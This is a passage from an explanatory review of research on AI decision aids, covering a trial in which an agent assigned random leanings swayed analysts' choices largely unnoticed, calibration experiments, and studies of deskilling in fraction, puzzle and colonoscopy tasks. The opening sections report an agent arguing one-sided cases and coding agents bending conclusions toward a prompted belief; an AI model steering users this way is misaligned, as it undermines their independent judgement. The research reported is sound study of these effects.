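A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour extending the service or ending it. Analysts could recommend either option or a compromise, a one-year trial. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The registered estimate of the effect is 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

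This is weak evidence that the fifth leaning had no effect. A simple comparison would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 54% and 36%, and this trial had about 25. The researchers also registered a test of whether the agent's leaning led analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That result was inconclusive too, at 23 points (p = 0.110).

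The agent may have had a much larger indirect effect on the recommendation, through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the leanings on those decisions to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the service. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

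The weak 17-point effect and the 82% figure are compatible because they concern different coin flips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst who follows all four leanings starts from an estimate of 3.5%, and that each leaning moves it up or down by one point:

| Leanings that raise the estimate | Resulting estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four | 5.5% or 7.5% | 5 in 16 |
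| Two | 3.5% | 6 in 16 |
| One or none | 1.5% or −0.5% | 5 in 16 |

The service clearly passes the board's test in the top row and clearly fails it in the bottom row. The agent's opinion on the recommendation itself can make much difference only in the middle row. By the time analysts reach the recommendation, the four earlier leanings have settled it for most of them. The researchers give a similar explanation, that once an analyst has an estimate, the threshold leaves little to decide.

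The 82% figure is still rough. It excludes analysts who recommended a one-year trial, leaving only about 38 people, judging from the percentages. The leanings would then have predicted about 31 of their recommendations correctly, compared with 23 for the constant guess. This advantage of eight people comes from an analysis that was not in the registered plan, so it needs to be tested again with new analysts.

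Influence can also enter at the last step, when an analyst draws conclusions from the estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes agents that analysed data on their own after a prompt stated a belief about the answer. One agent's estimates barely changed, but almost all of its conclusions came to support the belief. Researchers who measure influence at only one stage of an analysis can therefore miss most of it.

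### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts explained in a survey why they had picked each option over the alternative, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

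The survey asked analysts for their reasons but not for the sources of those reasons, so the answers don't show that the analysts were unaware of the sources. Someone who learned an argument from a textbook would normally give the argument without mentioning the textbook. The 77% figure also lacks a baseline. There are only a few good arguments for measuring yield against cost, and an analyst working alone might have thought of the same ones. The near-verbatim repetitions are harder to explain as independent reasoning.

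The analysts' confidence did not reveal the agent's influence either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation), analysts who followed every one of the agent's leanings averaged 71, and those who resisted at least one averaged 73.

Other evidence suggests that people can miss this kind of influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which people used a biased autocomplete tool to write essays on subjects such as the death penalty. Their attitudes shifted towards the tool's position, and most didn't notice. Warning them beforehand made no difference.

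Researchers could test awareness more directly by asking each analyst, "Would you have chosen the same option if the agent had recommended the other one?" If the analysts understood the agent's influence, about 72% would say no. If only 20% said no, most of the influence would have gone unnoticed. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that asking analysts how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it affected their work, as Turner (2026) argues in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

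### Persuasion or deference

The analysts may simply have responded sensibly to good arguments. The agent was honest, both options were defensible, and an expert who hears a sound case for one of them has no obvious reason to reject it. They also had some reason to trust the agent. Blinded reviewers found serious errors in the work of three of the 50 analysts who used it, compared with six of another 11 who chose to work without AI. Those 11 also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the analysts who used the agent. Because the 11 chose to work alone, they may have differed in other ways, but the gap in errors is large.

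Alternatively, the analysts may have deferred to the agent without weighing its arguments much. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent then argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation." That reply is ambiguous, since an analyst who had been convinced might write the same thing.

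Even if the agent had persuaded the analysts, their decisions would not be independent. The agent argued for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. An analyst who had weighed both cases would tend to make the same choice whichever way the coin landed, but the high flip rate means that most choices depended on which case the analyst happened to hear.

Researchers could separate the two readings by adding a condition in which the agent states its preference but gives no reasons. If the arguments changed the analysts' minds, the flip rate should fall sharply. A rate still near 72 points would mean the analysts were mostly deferring. A capable agent's preference is itself a small piece of evidence, so some deference can be sensible. The useful figure is therefore how much the arguments add to the flip rate.

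It would also help to add a condition in which the agent gives the best case for both options and then states its preference. Analysts who were persuaded by one-sided arguments should now mostly make up their own minds, while those who defer should still follow the preference. This condition would also test a remedy, because the researchers suggest that agents should present both cases or ask for the user's view first. Neither remedy is certain to work, since two-sided arguments didn't clearly improve accuracy in the study by Recchia and colleagues, and the 38 cases above show that stating a view first often doesn't stop people from changing it.

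### When many analysts use the same agent

A single analyst who chooses a defensible option has not made a mistake. The problem arises when other people treat several analysts' conclusions as independent. Suppose two analysts would each be equally likely to choose either option unaided. They would agree on any one decision 50% of the time and on all four about 6% of the time. If both use an agent with the same leanings and follow those leanings 86% of the time, they would agree on any one decision 76% of the time and on all four about 33% of the time. A board that commissioned a second opinion would find this agreement reassuring, although much of it would come from the agent.

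Ordinary agents also have consistent preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned leaning, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Those preferences may also be easy to change. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that telling a coding agent what to believe, without asking for a particular result, was enough to push its analyses towards that belief. However, an agent that isn't told to take sides might argue less forcefully than the one in the trial, so it could influence users less.

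Anthropic sells the agent it tested, so the finding that favours the product, a lower rate of serious errors, deserves more caution than the less flattering evidence of the agent's influence. Researchers outside the company could repeat the trial with other agents and a more consequential task.

Coding agents also make it easy to check whether such choices matter. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run them all. If the service passes the board's threshold in 15 of the 16, the agent's choice of analysis hardly matters. If it passes in eight, the board needs to know that before it reads anyone's recommendation. It can then decide for itself whether its members are shorter of land or money.

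## Whether people's confidence comes to match their accuracy

Nobody could say whether the analysts who used Anthropic's agent were too confident, because their decisions had no right answers. Where questions do have right answers, researchers can compare confidence with accuracy, but they often mix up three quantities:

- *The model's calibration* is the match between the probabilities a model states and how often it is right.
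- *Confidence in the model* is the probability a user gives to the model's answer being right.
- *Confidence in the final answer* is the probability a user gives to their own decision, after considering the advice.

Users can avoid overconfidence even when a chatbot is overconfident. If a chatbot attaches 90% confidence to a set of answers and only 70% of them are right, a user who has learned to read its "90%" as 70% is not overconfident. Users can also be poorly calibrated when the chatbot is well calibrated, because they may reject its good answers and stay just as sure of their own.

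A small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows how confidence and accuracy can separate. Participants got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. They knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done far better by copying it. (The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants.)

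### Knowing one's own ability

People who misjudge their own ability are likely to misjudge when they need advice. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much this harms their judgement. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Of these participants, 493 saw an AI's estimate with half of the photographs. The AI was an image classifier, not an LLM, and was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

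The researchers used the photographs judged without AI advice to measure each person's ability and calibration. Ability was the share of photographs the person judged correctly, and calibration was how close their average confidence came to that share. About 80% of people were overconfident when working alone, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. Less able people gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points (interval roughly 0.3 to 2.4). The estimates imply these gains for people one standard deviation above or below average:

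| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

An example with invented numbers shows how poor calibration wastes advice. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of two-option questions, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right depends on how good the user is:

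| User's real accuracy | Accuracy the user believes they have | Real chance that the AI is right when they disagree | Chance implied by the user's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 67% | 35% |
| 90% | 60% | 25% | 67% |

Overconfident users reject advice that is usually right, and underconfident users accept advice that is usually wrong. The data fit this account, since more confident participants lost more on photographs where the AI was right and less confident participants lost more where it was wrong.

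The study did not randomly assign calibration, so well-calibrated participants may have differed in other ways, such as being more comfortable with probabilities. General intelligence doesn't seem to explain the result, because adjusting for scores on a reasoning test barely changed it. Calibration made no clear difference to the accuracy of people who never saw the AI, which suggests that it matters specifically for using advice.

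Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI narrowed the accuracy gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9, and that perfect calibration would have narrowed it to 2.3. The least able were also among the worst calibrated, so they had the most to gain. The second estimate assumes that people trained to be calibrated would use advice as effectively as those who already were.

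### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

The photograph experiment measured how well people knew their unaided ability. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examined how well people judged their performance with an aid. In the first study, 246 people used ChatGPT-4o on 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. They scored 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had tried the same problems without AI in earlier research. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65.

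Participants thought they had scored 16.5, which was higher than any of their actual scores. They thought they would have scored 11.6 without ChatGPT, so they believed it had added 4.9 points. The comparison with the earlier group suggests that it added about 3.5. Overestimating ChatGPT's help therefore accounts for only about 1.4 points of their overestimate. The other 2.1 points came from overrating their unaided ability, assuming they would have scored about the same as the earlier group without ChatGPT.

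They also overrated the model, guessing on average that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems. In answer to an open question, 59% described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the problem and accepting the answer.

The second study had its own unaided group. The researchers promised participants in both groups extra pay if they estimated their scores accurately.

| | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
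|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated score | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Resolution (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing) | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The aided group's estimates were 3.5 points higher than the unaided group's, and its scores were 3.6 points higher. ChatGPT therefore improved performance without correcting people's existing tendency to overestimate themselves. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes this tendency to AI, but the second study doesn't support that, because people without AI overestimated themselves about as much.

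The ratings for individual answers even suggest that confidence matched accuracy more closely with ChatGPT. Weighted by accuracy, they average about 85 with ChatGPT and 75 without it, roughly 18 and 27 points above the percentage of right answers. However, participants gave these ratings on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and someone who chose 75 may not have meant a 75% chance of being right, so the estimated scores are easier to interpret.

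In both groups, confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking. People using ChatGPT were only 3.4 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2.

### Novices who were less overconfident

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found some improvement in calibration among 57 people with little biology training. Participants worked on difficult problems with either several LLMs or only ordinary internet sources. Both groups were badly overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, their average accuracy was about 45% with LLMs and 35% without them. Participants with LLMs were also more accurate at every level of stated confidence above 40%.

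This comparison leaves out how often people made such confident claims. Aided participants reported higher confidence throughout the tasks. If they claimed to be certain on half of their answers and the unaided group did so on a tenth, those claims would add about 27 points to the aided group's average overconfidence and only 6.5 to the unaided group's, even though each claim was more likely to be correct with the aid. The aid may therefore have made answers given with the same confidence more accurate without reducing overconfidence overall.

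The 10-point difference is also uncertain because so few people took part. Ten participants answered all the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and most of the others did a single coding task.

### Better calibration from a badly calibrated model

An aid might also teach people to state more accurate probabilities. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 participants predicted people's incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Their confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone, though less so when they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. But copying the AI's confidence can make people's calibration worse, because confidence that is justified for an accurate AI can be too high for a less accurate person.

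*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment that used this tendency. The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that white blood cells in photographs were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each one. Finally, they judged new cells without help or feedback. Their chance of a $4 bonus on this last part was one minus their Brier score, so giving honest probabilities gave them the best chance of winning it.

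The AI, an image classifier, was right about 94% of the time in all three conditions. Only the display differed:

- *Original probabilities.* The researchers had trained the classifier to predict averaged human judgements, so its probabilities were much more cautious than its accuracy justified.
- *Recalibrated probabilities.* A formula moved the same predictions towards 0% or 100% until they matched the classifier's accuracy. More than 80% of them were then at most 10% or at least 90%.
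- *Categories only.* Participants saw "blast" or "non-blast" with no probability.

| Display | AI's calibration error | Participants' calibration error before seeing the AI | Change in the final test (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.036 | 0.063 | −0.020 (−0.030 to −0.011) |
| Recalibrated | 0.005 | 0.062 | No clear change |
| Categories only | | 0.067 | No clear change |

Only the badly calibrated display, which showed the cautious AI's probabilities, improved people's calibration. The novices were right about 70% of the time at first, but almost half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. The recalibrated AI showed them near-certain probabilities, which were appropriate for a classifier that was right 94% of the time but too extreme for people who were right 70% of the time. The cautious AI's probabilities were closer to what the novices' own accuracy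 justified.

In a simplified example of the change, someone who is right 70% of the time and always claims 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.25² = 0.0625. If they lower the claim to 90%, the error falls to 0.20² = 0.04. These figures are close to the group's actual averages before and after.

Before they saw the AI, participants in this group had a Brier score of roughly 0.255, calculated from its components. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. By the final test, their score had improved to about 0.22.

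Participants mostly became more cautious in general, and did not clearly learn which cells deserved more doubt. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the group with the original display, but this gain was not clearly larger than in the other groups. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three. The researchers also corrected each person's probabilities for general overconfidence. If participants had learned to match their doubt to the difficulty of each cell, the corrected probabilities would have become more informative in the groups that saw the AI's probabilities. They improved only slightly in those groups, and no more than in the group that saw categories.

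The result depends on how well the display suits the learner, so a cautious AI might worsen an expert's underconfidence. The experiment covered only one visual task, with the final test in the same session. A display that teaches well may also be a poor aid during use. The paper cites earlier work in which people made better decisions when an AI exaggerated its confidence, because they followed it more. The researchers propose keeping the accurate figure available and labelling any teaching version as such, rather than secretly altering a model's probabilities.

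### When displayed confidence helps

An AI's resolution can matter more to its user than its accuracy, but the benefit also depends on how well both the AI and the user are calibrated. Suppose a person is right on 60% of two-option questions. A model is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 50% of the other half, or 70% overall. The person follows the model whenever its displayed confidence is higher than their own:

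| Model's displayed confidence on the two halves | Person's confidence in their own answers | What the person does | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 60% | Always follows the model | 70% |
| 90% and 50% | 60% | Follows it on the first half only | 75% |
| 99% and 80% | 60% | Always follows the model | 70% |
| 90% and 50% | 95% | Never follows the model | 60% |

The model in the first row is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. In the third row, the model's confidence distinguishes the two halves but is too high for both, so a person who trusts the stated numbers follows the model too often. With feedback, that person could learn that this model's "80%" answers are right only half the time, and reach 75% accuracy. In the last row, the display is as good as it could be, but the person gains nothing from it because they are overconfident.

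The dot-counting experiment by Li and Steyvers shows how much resolution matters in practice. They randomly gave 110 people one of five simulated AIs. Four of these were right 66% of the time and differed only in resolution, measured by AUC:

| AI's accuracy | AI's resolution (AUC) | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
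| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

People did as well with an AI that was right 55% of the time, but whose confidence was an almost perfect guide to its errors, as with one that was right 66% of the time. Real models' confidence may be a much poorer guide. The language models in the earlier trivia experiments had about the resolution shown in the second row, which added only 2 points compared with no resolution. The people counting dots also saw the right answer after each of 100 questions, so they could learn what the AI's confidence numbers meant, but few people who consult a chatbot get that feedback.

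Even a calibrated model can be hard to use if its confidence fits badly with the user's own. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study when the two fit together. Their condition, called alignment, is that an event never becomes less likely as the person's and the AI's confidence in it rise. An invented medical example shows how a calibrated AI can break it:

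| AI's probability of disease | Actual rate when the doctor suspects disease | Actual rate when the doctor doubts it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

If both kinds of case are equally common, the AI is perfectly calibrated. But for a doctor who already suspects disease, a higher number from the AI means disease is less likely. That doctor would make worse decisions by trusting the AI more when it is more confident.

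Alignment also makes an AI easier to learn from. Without it, a user has to learn the best decision for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. With 5 levels of their own and 10 of the AI's, that is 50 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need only 5 cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. If $H$ and $B$ are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels and $T$ is the number of decisions, the total loss from mistakes during learning compares as follows:

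$$\text{without alignment, in the worst case: at least of order } \sqrt{H B T}$$

$$\text{with alignment: at most of order } \sqrt{H T \log T}$$

The second formula does not include the number of AI confidence levels. The proof assumes that the user learns the outcome after every decision, and it describes an ideal learner rather than a typical person.

A chatbot's stated confidence may also not measure how likely its answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that when models were asked to rate that likelihood from 0 to 100, their ratings reflected their commitment to the answer more than whether it was right. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that LLMs cannot yet assess their own knowledge reliably, though training and prompting can improve this.

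Users still respond to the certainty an AI displays. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI displayed more certainty, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the effect of showing an LLM's uncertainty also depends on how it is shown. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often, but no better at finding its errors. Giving one level of uncertainty for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final decisions, which would help those who start out overconfident. Showing uncertainty about relations within the answer also lowered their confidence, but they clicked fewer links and searched the web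 less. They seem to have relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of checking the answer themselves.

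## Effects of repeated use and of taking the aid away

The people counting dots had 100 questions to get used to their AI. Most experiments on decision aids give users much less time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that they fit into a single session, and they therefore measure people who have barely used the aid. Even the field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs followed them for only about two months after they received their adviser.

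Someone who uses an aid every day may behave quite differently after six months than in the first session. An early mistake can make them distrust the aid, while a long run of good advice can lead them to stop checking it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes errors, and then miss the few it does make. Users' own skill can also decline because they get less practice at deciding alone, or improve because they learn from the aid. Results from a first session may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people perform with the aid six months later.

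### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these changes. Let $Y_t(\text{past}, \text{now})$ be people's average accuracy in month $t$, where 1 means with the aid and 0 means without it. For example, $Y_t(1,0)$ is the average accuracy of people who had the aid every month until now and have just lost it. In an invented trial, accuracy in month six is 60% for people who have never had the aid, 68% for people using it for the first time, 63% for people who have had it throughout, and 56% for people who have just lost it.

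| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global, $\tau_t$ | $Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ | 63 − 60 = +3 points |
| Immediate, $\delta_t$ | $Y_t(0,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ | 68 − 60 = +8 points |
| Habituation, $\Delta_t$ | $Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,1)$ | 63 − 68 = −5 points |
| Skilling, $\lambda_t$ | $Y_t(1,0) - Y_t(0,0)$ | 56 − 60 = −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the accuracy of first-time users cancels out:

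$$\delta_t + \Delta_t = [Y_t(0,1) - Y_t(0,0)] + [Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,1)] = Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,0) = \tau_t$$

A hospital deciding whether to adopt this aid should expect a gain of 3 points by month six, though a single-session trial would have led it to expect 8. The habituation effect of −5 is the part of the initial benefit lost with repeated use, which the hospital might recover through better training or a better interface. Users may have started to accept everything the aid suggests or to ignore all of it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

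The loss of skill matters when the aid is unavailable. If the aid is unavailable for a share $u$ of decisions, the average gain is $3(1-u) - 4u$ points, which is positive as long as $u$ is below about 43%. An aid that fails one day a month would still be worth having on average, but the hospital would need a plan for that day.

In the same example, the hospital would overestimate the aid's benefit if it tested its regular users without the aid for a week. Their accuracy would drop from 63% to 56%, so the aid would appear to add 7 points. The real gain is 3 points, because the other 4 come from skill that the users would have had if they had never used the aid. The randomised Kenyan clinic trial may have had a related problem, since many officers in its control group had probably used the tool before.

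An aid may also confuse people on the first day but help them once they have learned to use it. Anyone judging it by a single-session trial would reject it. For such aids, Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting people practise before they use the aid on real decisions.

### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, a trial needs all four kinds of people in the same month. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns some people to have the aid throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop at different times. A small part of such a trial might look like this:

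| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Aid | Aid | Aid | Aid |
| Never | No aid | No aid | No aid | No aid |
| Starts in month 3 | No aid | No aid | Aid | Aid |
| Stops in month 3 | Aid | Aid | No aid | No aid |

In month 3, the groups match the four conditions in the worked example. The full design also has groups that start or stop using the aid in months 2 and 4. Every comparison is within one month, so a change in the patients or in staff experience affects all the groups and does not look like an effect of the aid.

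Researchers often randomise each case instead, so that a doctor has the aid for one patient and not for the next, as in the Madrid trial with simulated patients. This method works if earlier decisions don't affect later ones, but it gives a biased answer if people adapt to the aid. A doctor who has the aid for half of their cases never develops the habits of a full-time user, and their unaided decisions are no longer those of someone who has never used it.

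Wang and Baiocchi calculate the size of this bias for several simple patterns of behaviour. In one, people agree with the aid more often as they use it more. Let $p$ be the share of cases with the aid, $\mu$ the aid's accuracy, and $\beta$ the increase in agreement that full-time use eventually produces. In a long trial, the estimated global effect is then wrong by:

$$\text{bias} = -(1-p)(2\mu - 1)\beta$$

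Suppose a trial provides the aid on half of the cases, the aid is right 80% of the time, and people who have it on every case become 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. On a yes-or-no decision, agreeing with the aid gives an 80% chance of being right and disagreeing gives 20%, so the rise in agreement adds 12 points of accuracy. If agreement rises only half as much among the trial's participants because they have the aid half as often, the trial underestimates the benefit of full-time use by 6 points. If people instead tire of false alerts and start to ignore the aid, the same kind of trial overestimates the benefit of a reasonably accurate aid.

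Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with this kind of adaptation. However, their own design gives noisy estimates, because few people start or stop having the aid in any one month. In their simulations of growing agreement, it had a lower total error than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 decision makers when $\beta$ was 0.2, and more than about 3,700 when $\beta$ was 0.05. Most of the trials with doctors described earlier had fewer than 110. Researchers who need only the global effect can estimate it more efficiently by assigning each person to have the aid always or never.

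The formal results also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and gives a single recommendation. Large language models fit neither assumption, because their answers depend on what the user types and can change as information about the user accumulates. The four comparisons still make sense for a chatbot, but a negative habituation effect could come from the user, the model or both. Keeping the same model version throughout would rule out version changes as a cause. The results also assume that participants don't influence each other, which is unlikely among colleagues in the same clinic, so a trial may need to randomise whole clinics.

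### Fractions and reading without the chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people in the US, that measured something close to a skilling effect. In the first two, participants did 11 or 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions, five with the chatbot and three without.

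People with the chatbot solved more of the fraction problems while they had it. Afterwards they did worse than people who had worked alone throughout:

| Experiment | People analysed | Right answers after removal: chatbot group / control | Questions skipped after removal: chatbot group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
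| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is inflated. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the chatbot group, which left more weak participants in the chatbot group. In the second experiment, the researchers based the exclusions on a test that everyone took at the start without help. The gap shrank to 6 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 12, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The reading experiment gives better evidence that people gave up more often.

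A negative skilling effect may mean that the chatbot kept people from improving, rather than that they lost an ability they once had. The control group had just practised on 11 problems, while many people in the chatbot group had copied the answers. A third group that spent the same time on something unrelated would help to separate lost practice from lost skill. Annoyance at losing the chatbot could also explain some of the result. In the second experiment the control group lost a sidebar too, but it held only solutions they had already seen, which is a much smaller loss than a chatbot that could answer every problem. Nobody earned more for a right answer, so people had little reason to persist.

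In the second experiment, participants also reported how they had used the chatbot:

| Reported use | Share of chatbot group | Right answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the results don't show that asking for hints protects people's skill. People who ignored the chatbot (last row) scored 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had any help. The most likely explanation is that those who ignored it were better at fractions or more motivated. The groups had similar scores on the opening test, but that test had only three easy questions. To test the value of hints, researchers would have to assign some people to a chatbot that gives only hints. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial that did something similar with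 high-school students. Practising maths with GPT-4 lowered the students' later unaided scores, and a version designed as a tutor partly reduced the harm.

All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over months of use.

### Logic puzzles with paid help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 people to solve puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of the point earned for solving a puzzle. The helper was a simulation that was always right, not a language model.

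The researchers randomly assigned the price of help. They measured performance as the number of objects placed correctly per minute:

| Condition | People | Average requests | Improvement from first to last unaided phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help available | 42 | | +1.95 |
| Help at 0.18 points | 39 | 3.3 | +1.66 |
| Help at 0.10 points | 43 | 6.7 | +1.32 |

All three groups improved on average. The groups with cheaper help seem to have learned less, but the difference between the top and bottom rows could easily be due to chance (p just under 0.10 on a one-sided test, which makes an effect easier to find). Accuracy in the last phase was the same in all three groups. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while people who had had none took 92.

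People who chose to ask for help at least once later placed 3.42 objects per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. The 33 people who never asked, out of the 82 who could, may have found the puzzles easy. People who spent more of the middle phase thinking before they asked improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. This fits the idea that help does harm when it replaces thinking, but it could also mean that more determined people both think longer and learn faster. Once the researchers adjusted for the assigned price, the interval for the link between thinking time and improvement just included zero.

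Wu and colleagues predicted people's final unaided performance from their performance in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for those who had used help and too low for those who had not. Anyone who assesses staff or students only by their aided work will probably also overestimate how well they would do without help.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill among professionals comes from colonoscopy and involves a tool that marks possible growths on live video, not a language model. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma,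 a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a drop of 6.0 points, interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Measuring a skilling effect requires comparing former users with people who never had the aid, over the same period. This study had no such comparison group, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall in detection. The share of men among the patients rose, but that does not explain the fall, because men had more adenomas and detection should have gone up. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether chance alone decided which patients had a procedure without AI after the tool arrived. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

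A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, before they had a similar tool, while they used it, and after it was gone. They counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
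|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall of about 5 points, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial was also a before-and-after comparison, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill among the less experienced doctors, who did their last set of procedures about 17 months after their first.

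Trainees might even benefit from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than those who trained without it, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI exposure has distorted earlier trials. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without. If some of the doctors working without AI had already used it and lost skill, part of that 8-point gap would reflect their lost skill rather than a benefit from AI, as in the worked example. Zhou cautions that nobody can tell whether this happened without checking who had used the tool in each trial.

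### Whether users become more selective

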